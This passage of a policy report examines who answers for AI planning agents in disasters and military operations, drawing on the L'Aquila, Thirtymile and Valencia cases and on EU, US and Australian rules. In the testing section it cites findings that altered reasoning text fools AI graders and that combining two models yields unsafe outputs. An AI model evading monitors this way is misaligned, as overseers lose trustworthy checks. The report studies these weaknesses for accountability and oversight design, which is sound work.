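The split between the 16 deaths and the 13 reflects how hard it is to prove that a message caused someone's death. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that the courts considered each victim separately. They asked whether the message had reassured the victim, whether it had been decisive in keeping her indoors, and whether without it she would still have been outside at 3.32. Defence lawyers argued that the residents' free choice broke the causal chain. The supreme court disagreed, but it required both a sound generalisation about how people behave and evidence that the generalisation applied in the particular case.

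De Bernardinis could not easily claim to have relied on the meeting's advice. As Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* noted, he cited the scientists' assurance before they had met, and earthquake experts later rejected the claim about energy. Bertolaso had made the same claim in a phone call the day before, which suggests it was circulating in the department. Bertolaso was not a defendant in this trial, although he had decided the meeting's purpose.

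Imperiale and Vanclay think the trial also exposed a broader failure. The region's technical head of civil protection attended the meeting, but nobody asked him about emergency plans or local preparedness. The scientists mostly discussed whether an earthquake was coming. It might have been more useful to discuss what residents should do if one struck.

### The Thirtymile fire commander

On 10 July 2001, the Thirtymile fire in Washington State killed four US Forest Service firefighters. Ellreese Daniels was both their crew boss and the incident commander. His crew were resting when two fire engines drove up the canyon road to fight small fires that had started nearby. Daniels and 13 others joined the effort, and the fire trapped them. The four died on a rocky slope beside the road.

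More than five years later, federal prosecutors charged Daniels with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and seven of making false statements, according to HeraldNet's *Crew boss charged in wildfire deaths*. The Spokesman-Review's *Thirtymile fire commander gets three-month jail term* reported that no incident commander had previously faced federal criminal charges over decisions that led to wildfire deaths.

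In April 2008 prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges before they reached a jury, and Daniels pleaded guilty to two misdemeanour counts of making false statements. One prosecutor told Nicholas Geranios of the Associated Press that the agreement recognised "the evidence and the law as it exists". A judge sentenced Daniels to three years' probation, including three months in jail on work release.

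Both false statements concerned who was to blame, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Fire Incident Commander Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (2008). Daniels told investigators he did not remember any contact with the engine crews when they arrived, but a foreman had stopped and told him in person that the engines would go up the road. Daniels also falsely claimed he had repeatedly told the firefighters on the rocks to come down, which led investigators to conclude that the firefighters who died had disobeyed him. According to a court filing quoted by Wildfire Today, prosecutors believed he had lied to save his career.

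Because of the plea, no court decided whether Daniels's decisions at the fire were criminal. The case is weak evidence about how much risk an incident commander may take, but it shows how much an inquiry can depend on the commander's own account. A planning agent's log might not have helped, because the foreman spoke to Daniels face to face and the other conversation never took place.

After the fire, Congress required the Agriculture Department's inspector general to investigate when a wildfire traps and kills Forest Service firefighters. The families therefore get an investigator from outside the Forest Service without having to ask for an independent inquiry, as an officer wounded at Port Shuaiba had to do.

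### The late flood alert in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 234 people in the Spanish province of Valencia, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana deniega la condición de víctima*. The regional government sent a warning to mobile phones at 8.11 p.m. El País' *El Tribunal Superior valenciano confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (2026) reports that most of the victims were already dead by then.

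A judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, and her deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, for suspected negligent homicide and negligent injury. Neither has stood trial. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that Ruiz Tobarra extended the inquiry to April 2027. In early December 2026 she was still adding recordings of emergency calls to the case, including one from 3.25 p.m. in which a coordinator called the situation in two inland towns "desperate" (Infobae, *La jueza de la dana incorpora más audios del 29O*, 2026).

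The emergency committee met at about 5 p.m., and the deputy director of emergencies, Jorge Suárez, soon suggested telling people to stay indoors. According to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*, the committee then concentrated on a dam that might fail and overlooked the Poyo ravine, which began to overflow at about six. Between five and six the emergency line received 2,438 calls, or one every second and a half. Technicians in the next room were overwhelmed and did not tell the committee about the ravine.

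The alert system itself was not slow. The judge found that a technician validated the message in 2 minutes and 35 seconds and that an effective warning could have gone out at 5.20, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. The officials spent some of the lost time on the Valencian wording and on legal advice. They also discarded a draft that told people to stay indoors, and the final text only advised against travel.

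#### The officials' defences

Pradas argues that the national weather service and the river authority gave her too little information. Ruiz Tobarra replies that the weather warnings came early enough and that the regional government had a duty to look for information itself, by contacting the affected towns and analysing the emergency calls. In an order reported in Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana* (2026), she rejected the argument that the national government should have taken over, because regional law made the regional authorities responsible for warning the public.

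Video from the meeting seriously weakened another defence, that the alert was a matter for technicians. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) reports that the judge found Pradas had given instructions about the content and had said she must see the next message before it went out. Defence sources told Diari València that Pradas has since admitted writing the notes on a draft (*Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*).

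Her lawyers also sought records showing what each agency knew, hour by hour. They asked that Pilar Bernabé, the national government's former delegate in the region, hand over all her communications about the emergency that day. A court refused in November 2026, ruling that the request was too general and would intrude on her privacy, according to Europa Press' *La Audiencia rechaza la petición de Pradas y Argüeso*. An inquiry could obtain an agency's own software records more easily than messages on a witness's phone.

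Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, spent much of the afternoon at lunch with a journalist. Ruiz Tobarra asked the regional high court to investigate him, partly because his chief of staff had sent Pradas messages opposing a general order to stay indoors. The chief of staff says the messages were not binding orders. The high court refused in March 2026 and again in April. It found no solid evidence that Mazón took part in the decision about the alert, and held that he had no legal duty to act because the rules put Pradas in charge of the emergency response. laSexta's *El TSJV confirma su decisión de no investigar a Carlos Mazón* quotes the order at length.

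In September 2026 Mazón used this ruling to avoid answering questions in a parliamentary inquiry, saying that only the courts could judge his criminal responsibility (Cerrada, 2026, *Mazón se escuda en el auto que rechazó investigarle por la Dana*). That is true, but the committee could still ask him to explain what he did that afternoon, because a ruling that an official had no criminal duty does not settle whether he did his job.

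Even with strong evidence of negligence, a court must still decide whether the negligence caused the deaths. In October 2026 Ruiz Tobarra found clear signs that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented some deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, if they had done their jobs. She has refused to include a man who fell down the stairs during a power cut the next morning. If she sends the two officials to trial and a court convicts them, the administration may also have to pay compensation, because Spanish law makes it secondarily liable for harm its officials cause in the course of their duties (TodoAlicante, 2025).

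### Relying on advice

In L'Aquila and Valencia, officials tried to attribute public messages to other people. The Italian courts attributed the television interview to the man who gave it. Ruiz Tobarra is attributing the alert partly to Pradas, because Pradas controlled its wording and timing.

The Italian scientists went free although their advice may well have encouraged complacency. That seems fair, since they answered the questions they were asked and did not decide what the public was told. The supplier of a planning agent could make a similar argument. But the scientists had to defend their reasoning in court, and because an agent cannot do that, somebody at the agency or the supplier would have to explain why it proposed one evacuation route and not another.

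Officials could also draw an unfortunate lesson from Pradas's handwritten notes, that changing a draft leaves evidence of involvement. An incident commander might think it safer to sign an agent's plan without changing it. The judge's other reasoning makes this a poor strategy, because she holds that an official with a legal duty to warn people must look for the relevant information. If a Spanish court accepts this, signing an AI-generated plan unchanged will not help an official who ignored hundreds of calls about a flooded road.

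In Mazón's case, by contrast, holding the highest office did not create a criminal duty to act. The Valencian court asked which post the emergency rules had put in charge, whereas a military commander answers for what happens under her command because of her post. These conclusions are tentative because the three cases come from different legal systems, one ended in a plea bargain, and another has not reached trial.

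### AI tools in emergency management

#### Forecasting models

Forecasting models estimate what a storm, river or fire will do, and people decide how to respond. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model operationally in February 2025 and reported that it outperformed the centre's conventional model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. In June 2025 Google said that, in its own test on past storms, its experimental cyclone model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storms' true positions than those of a leading conventional system.

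AI has also improved flood forecasts. Nearing and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that an AI model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead, about as reliably as an established global system could on the day. Floods are harder to predict in a normally dry ravine that fills within hours. Better forecasts might not have changed much in Valencia, if the judge is right that the officials had enough warning and failed to act on it.

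#### Dispatch

Some software helps dispatchers assess emergency calls. In a randomised trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested a system in Copenhagen that monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On its own, the software detected 85 per cent of cases, against 77.5 per cent for dispatchers working without it. The researchers showed dispatchers the alert in about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. In flagged calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

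One possible reason is that only about one in eight alerts was for a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had grounds to doubt them. The software is old by AI standards, and a newer system might do better. Even so, the trial is a reason not to judge a tool by its accuracy alone, because a model can outperform dispatchers and still hardly improve their decisions.

#### Planning tools and agents

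FEMA has used image analysis to help assess damage after disasters. In a pilot that the Department of Homeland Security described in January 2025, FEMA also tested generative AI for drafting parts of local hazard mitigation plans, which communities write to reduce damage from future disasters. Local planners have months to correct such a draft, so a mistake in it is much less dangerous than one made during a fire.

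Researchers have also tried language models on plans for live emergencies. In 2023, Goecks and Waytowich, who work on military AI, presented DisasterResponseGPT, a language model with planning guidelines in its instructions. It produced several response plans within seconds, and in preliminary results they were comparable to human-written plans. An agent would go further, for example by looking up road closures, running a traffic simulation and revising evacuation zones as a fire moved.

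There is far less public evidence about AI planning agents than about forecasting models. A forecaster can check thousands of predictions a year against the actual weather. Large evacuations are rare, and nobody can rerun one with different zones to see whether more people would have escaped.

### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

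These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed high-risk duties, and those for dispatch and triage systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, emergency services have to rely on national law and their own rules.

The list names dispatch and triage but not evacuation planning, so an agent that only draws evacuation zones may not be high-risk. If it also sends ambulances or fire engines to those zones, it probably counts as high-risk. A supplier might still argue that its agent only does preparatory work, which the act exempts in some cases.

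The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion would cover the planning agent at the river crossing. It would not apply if a force lent the same agent to a civilian flood response, because the agent's use would no longer be exclusively military. This matters in countries like Spain, whose armed forces include a unit for civilian emergencies.

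In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that controls safety-critical functions in several sectors, including emergency services, is presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

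The memorandum binds federal agencies but does not apply to national security systems. It also does not cover the states, counties and cities that manage most evacuations. A county that buys an agent with its own money may follow the same practices, but no federal official will check whether it does.

### An evacuation map with a missing bridge

Suppose a wildfire is 90 minutes from a valley with 1,200 cars. An AI planning agent drafts the evacuation zones and assigns half the cars to each of two roads. Each road can carry 600 cars an hour, so the evacuation should take an hour. The incident commander signs the plan after five minutes, and the sheriff orders the evacuation. But the agent used an old road map. A flood destroyed the bridge on the eastern road last winter, as the county's current map shows.

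With one road, the evacuation takes two hours. Even if no driver wastes time on the eastern road, 900 cars have left when the fire arrives and 300 are still in the valley. Several people die. The plan had shown half an hour to spare, so questioning it did not seem urgent.

The fire agency would normally investigate first, and it can discipline the incident commander. She has to explain why she approved the routes without asking how old the map was. If several agencies shared command, each agency's representative approved the plan and can expect the same question from their own employer.

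A prosecutor would need to prove more than that the commander signed the order carelessly, at least where the law requires gross negligence. If nobody had told her about the bridge, a charge would probably fail. The case would be much stronger if a deputy had radioed that the bridge was gone and she had left the order unchanged. The prosecutor would also have to show, as in L'Aquila, that particular victims would have escaped with a correct plan. That might be possible for a family who drove to the missing bridge and turned back, but it would be harder for people who had never tried to leave.

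The sheriff ordered the evacuation, so he too can face an inquiry, questions from the county's governing board and, if he is elected, the voters. He would have a fair defence if he relied on the commander's judgement about routes. That defence is weaker if his own road patrols knew about the bridge, because he was then best placed to notice the mistake.

Families could sue the county in a state court, where they would have to overcome the state's immunity rules and perhaps show that the county owed a duty to them in particular. If a federal team was running the response, the claim would go to a federal court, and the discretionary function exception would be the main obstacle. The government's lawyers would describe the choice of routes as a judgement made under pressure. The families would look for a rule requiring someone to confirm that each road was open. If they found one and nobody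 had followed it, the exception would probably not apply to that failure.

The supplier could also be sued, particularly if it had promised that the agent used current road data. The supplier would have a stronger defense if the county had chosen the old map and never connected the new one. Whoever was responsible for the connection might then be blamed. That person might be a technician in the roads department who had never heard of the agent. She might have updated the county's map after the flood, as her job required, without being told that the fire agency was planning evacuations from a copy.

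## Assigning responsibility before an agent is used

The roads technician in the wildfire example has a good excuse, because nobody told her that the fire agency was planning evacuations from a copy of her map. An organisation can remove excuses like hers before anyone relies on an agent. It can name an officer for each job the agent does, put the agent's permissions in writing, have lawyers review it, record its searches, give somebody the power to suspend it, and arrange for an inquiry that can find fault. Each measure helps with only some failures.

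### Australia's Accountable Officers

According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia formally requires every function that relies on AI to have a named official, the Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions, decisions and results. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology. Because Blycha and colleagues discuss this officer together with the chain of command, a reader might picture a field commander.

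The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) defines the Accountable Officer as the official accountable for a capability at its current stage, from research to retirement. Its examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who run equipment programmes. When an agent moves from purchase into service, another official takes over. The outgoing officer must first document the transfer and explain the known risks, limits and controls. Officials stay accountable for what they did at earlier stages, and an Accountable Officer who delegates authority down the chain of command stays accountable too.

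At the river crossing, the Accountable Officer would probably be whoever manages the planning agent for the whole force, and might work far from the headquarters. Making this manager accountable is useful because, although the commander already answers for the strike, nobody obviously answers for the agent's database connections. An investigator could ask the manager why the agent went into service without access to medical records.

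The policy has no rule for dividing accountability between that manager and the commander. It makes the Accountable Officer answerable for "outcomes", which, taken literally, includes the strike. It contains no penalties. The outside bodies it lists, such as parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, mostly examine the department's performance rather than one official's decisions.

Still, it is stricter than the standard that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2024) set for civilian agencies. Under it, an accountable official answered for carrying out the government's AI policy but not for the agency's uses of AI, and an agency could split the job between several people. This may have changed, because ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for information technology, reports that a new version of the civilian policy took effect in December 2025.

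A named officer can fail for ordinary reasons. She may have 30 systems to look after, be too senior to hear about a missing database, or have taken over last month from someone who left vague handover notes.

### British, NATO and American requirements

Britain's defence ministry adopted an AI strategy in 2022 and issued a directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, in 2024. It has also appointed a "responsible AI" officer in each of its component organisations. These officers can make sure that their organisations follow the rules, but an investigator may still have to find out who was responsible for a particular agent.

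NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes responsibility and accountability among its principles. In her 2023 chapter, Kate Devitt called it the strongest international commitment to responsible military AI to date. The principle requires clear human responsibility but doesn't specify which post holds it, so each member has to choose one. Members that share an agent in a coalition headquarters also need to agree on who answers for it.

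American policy has emphasised commanders and human judgment more than a named owner for each system. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had finished updating Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 assigns longer-term work to a Pentagon steering committee. DefenseScoop (2025) reported from the bill text that the committee must study several technologies, including "agentic algorithms". It must also develop a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", according to the Institute for Law & AI. This work may lead to clear duties later, but a committee does not adequately replace an officer whom an inquiry can question.

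According to the Arms Control Association, the version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, and largely follows text from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

The House text fits the river crossing better. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems for operational planning, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording would cover a planning agent that never controls a weapon, because coverage depends on how a system affects a decision.

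Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interpreted both versions as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. Negotiators were still reconciling them in late November. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not specify who is responsible, so much will depend on whether the final rules require the department to name a person.

### Written limits and legal review

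The officer named as responsible for an agent needs to know what she is answering for. A written grant of authority can list the agent's tasks, the databases it must search, the tools it may use, whether it may send orders or start other agents, and when its permission expires. The officer must agree before an engineer adds a tool.

The list achieves little unless the software enforces it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can do whatever its tools allow, whether or not a commander has authorised it. Blycha and colleagues would therefore turn the limits into rules, which a separate piece of software would check before the agent acts. In their fictional example, a rescue drone carries these rules on a dedicated chip that blocks any manoeuvre outside the mission plan, even when the drone has lost contact. Some uses of force would have to pass several designated officers' software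 checks. Blycha and colleagues are arguing for their own architecture, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

Rules like these suit conditions that a program can test. For example, the rule "Put no building on a target list without querying the medical register" would have identified the clinic if the register was up to date. "Spare civilians" is too vague for a program to enforce. Blycha and colleagues also want software to reject data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify, but the old depot list would have passed that check because it came from the proper source and nobody had tampered with it.

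Lawyers can also examine an agent before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Australian defence staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether AI in a weapon system needs such a review. A planning agent may not count as a weapon, though a state could decide that using one to plan strikes is a new method of warfare. The lawyers might then approve the agent for drawing up target lists on the condition that officers have time to verify every building, and whoever accepted that condition would answer for breaking it.

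A legal review applies to the system the lawyers saw. Blycha and colleagues think a model update or learning in the field should lead to another review. But an agent's memory can change its behaviour without an update, so lawyers who wait for a new version number would miss some changes.

### What tests can support

The Australian policy requires the Accountable Officer to document and accept an agent's risks, which is hard to do without knowing what the agent's tests established. Richard and colleagues drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind these practices.

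| What established tests assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent invents new actions as it works |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses what to read |
| The connected systems stay the same | Engineers can add tools and databases after certification |
| Repeated runs come from one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
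| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour with no new version |
| The goal is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents work from text that other agents have just written |
| A person can supervise the system | She may lack an accurate picture of it, or the time to step in |

Justified confidence can be divided into three parts: a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. With agents, the argument is the weak part. Even if a supplier has run every required test properly, an officer may have little reason to think the agent will behave the same way next month.

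The published practices therefore don't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for operational planning". Richard and colleagues think that tests could support narrower claims as the methods mature:

- **The agent suits a stated job under stated conditions.** Makers of driverless cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Military conditions are harder to declare because an enemy will try to change them.
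- **Its steps are sound as well as its answer.** Such a test could catch an agent that skips the medical register, even in runs where the target list happens to be correct.
- **Software blocks certain actions before they take effect.**
- **Its results vary within a measured range.** Testers repeat a task from the same starting memory and record how much the runs differ.

Measuring the range of an agent's behaviour takes many runs. If an agent searches the medical register in all 50 independent runs, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it skips the register in fewer than about 6 per cent of runs.

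Testers might save effort by having an AI model grade each step, but these graders are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They also cite an experiment with two models that each complied with an attacker less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. Good results for each subagent are therefore weak evidence about the whole planning system.

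Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing human supervision, which would take experiments with people. They argue that until someone sets criteria for adequate supervision, a promise of human oversight is based on an operator's presence, not on evidence that she is overseeing anything. Many of the newer methods they discuss exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters.

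### Approval that expires

If an agent can change after its tests, its approval can't be final. Richard and colleagues call the decision to field such a system "a continuing act", because some of the evidence appears only once the system is in use. They suggest giving the remaining uncertainty an owner and expiry conditions. The natural owner is whoever approved the agent, since that person could have refused.

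As a routine check, the officer can keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, give it a sample of the working agent's requests, and compare the two sets of results. She can require a new approval when engineers connect another database or when the agent's behaviour moves outside its measured range. Researchers have not settled how much change should trigger a new test, so she will have to choose a threshold and justify it.

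The officer should also write down what nobody knows, specifically enough that others can act on it. For example, she might write that nobody has tested the agent on districts whose records changed in the past two years. At the river crossing, the two officers would have known from that sentence which buildings to check first.

Somebody also needs the power to suspend the agent between reviews. With that power, the intelligence officer who caught the mislabelled aid station could have stopped the agent from drafting target lists until engineers connected the medical database. Someone close to the users should hold this power, because users see the failures first. Nobody will use it if the headquarters has cut so many staff that it cannot plan without the agent, or if superiors punish anyone who slows things down. A partial suspension is easier to order, because the agent can keep searching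 for information while people choose the targets.

An approval with a fixed end date may expire in the middle of a battle. But an approval that lasts until someone withdraws it can stay in force just because a busy officer hasn't reviewed it. A sensible compromise is to limit what the agent may do when its approval expires, without switching it off.

### Records and inquiries

A log of the agent's searches doesn't show what it failed to search. A headquarters can largely solve this problem by keeping a catalogue of every database it could consult. Software can then compare the catalogue with the log and list the unsearched databases on the plan. The commander might see that the agent searched nine of 12 databases and that the medical register was one of the three it left out.

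This fails if nobody at the headquarters knows that a database exists, because the catalogue will not list it. With 300 possible sources, the list of omissions would also be too long to read in five minutes, so somebody would have to mark the essential sources beforehand.

Other tools can record the source, arrival time and route of each piece of information, or capture a whole run so that investigators can replay it. Richard and colleagues warn that a replay includes only the exchanges that the tool captured. A trace also lists the records that the agent used, but it doesn't prove which of them caused a mistake.

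These records help only if they reach someone with the power to act on them. Before using an agent, a ministry can decide who will appoint the inquiry after a serious failure, whether investigators may question the supplier and officials outside the chain of command, whether they may recommend discipline, and when parliament will receive the findings. The Port Shuaiba inquiry was not looking for wrongdoing, and the Minab report remains unpublished. A determined minister might still delay a report, but she would have to break the rules openly. Australia's policy lists reviews after incidents as a control but does not specify who leads them.

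### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive would put many of these decisions into one document, which a commander signs before an operation. It would describe the system and its weak points, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and subordinates, and specify the records to keep for later review.

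Preparing a commander before she uses an agent matters more than getting her signature. Devitt wants commanders to work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulations would slow down a fast system so that the commander can follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance vehicle, so that her attention doesn't drift.

Devitt borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine, where misleading or insufficient information can undermine a patient's directive. Devitt thinks a commander cannot be morally responsible for what she authorised if others told her only part of the truth to suit their own agenda. Under this rule, a programme office that hid the agent's earlier mistakes from the river-crossing commander could not use her signature to hold her responsible.

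The main weakness of this approach, as Devitt concedes, is that people are bad at deciding in advance. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites a large body of evidence that fails to link them to important outcomes. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and one conversation can hardly cover every situation that may arise, and planning for a battle is unlikely to be easier.

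Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not later withdraw from the agreement. Her reply is more convincing for smart torpedoes and mine-rescue robots, two of her examples, than for a planning agent that reorders its priorities as it works. A directive for a planning agent therefore needs a rule for situations that nobody foresaw. For instance, the agent might have to stop proposing targets in any district where the front line has moved since the commander signed the directive.

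### Who decides what at the river crossing

An armed force could fill in a table like this one before the river-crossing headquarters starts using the agent. The posts are examples, since armies organise their staffs differently.

| Decision | Who holds it | What that person must know | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which databases the agent can search | The headquarters' data officer | Which systems hold corrections, and which ones the agent cannot reach | The chief of intelligence |
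| Whether the agent is fit for use | The Accountable Officer | What the tests support, and what nobody has tested | The head of the armed forces, and parliament through the minister |
| What the agent may do here, and until when | The commander, within the Accountable Officer's limits | Its recent failures | The next higher commander |
| Whether to suspend it | The duty officer | What counts as a serious failure, and how to stop every subagent | The commander |
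| What to ask the agent for | A planning officer | Which sources the task requires | The chief of plans |
| How many people check the list, and for how long | The commander, or a higher headquarters if it sets the deadline | How long a proper check takes | The next commander up from whoever decides |
| Whether each building is what the list claims | The two checking officers, each for named entries | What a source independent of the agent shows | The commander |
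| Whether to approve the plan | The commander | Which sources the agent did not search, and which buildings nobody checked | The next higher commander, and a court if she may have committed a crime |

This table makes the data officer answerable for the unread database. She cannot claim that she never decided to leave it out, because deciding was her job. If she asked to have the database connected and an official refused, the inquiry can turn to that official.

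The table can also do harm. Suppose the data officer covers 60 systems, arrived last month and has no power to make engineers connect anything. Naming her does not help the clinic, and it puts her in the moral crumple zone, where the inquiry can easily blame her for a failure she had little power to prevent. Before she accepts the job, she should be able to state in writing how much time and authority she needs. If a superior refuses her request, the superior's name should replace hers in the table.

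The same goes for the two checking officers. If each needs two minutes per building and they get an hour for 400 buildings, they can check 60 between them. They can answer for those 60, and whoever set the one-hour limit answers for the other 340.
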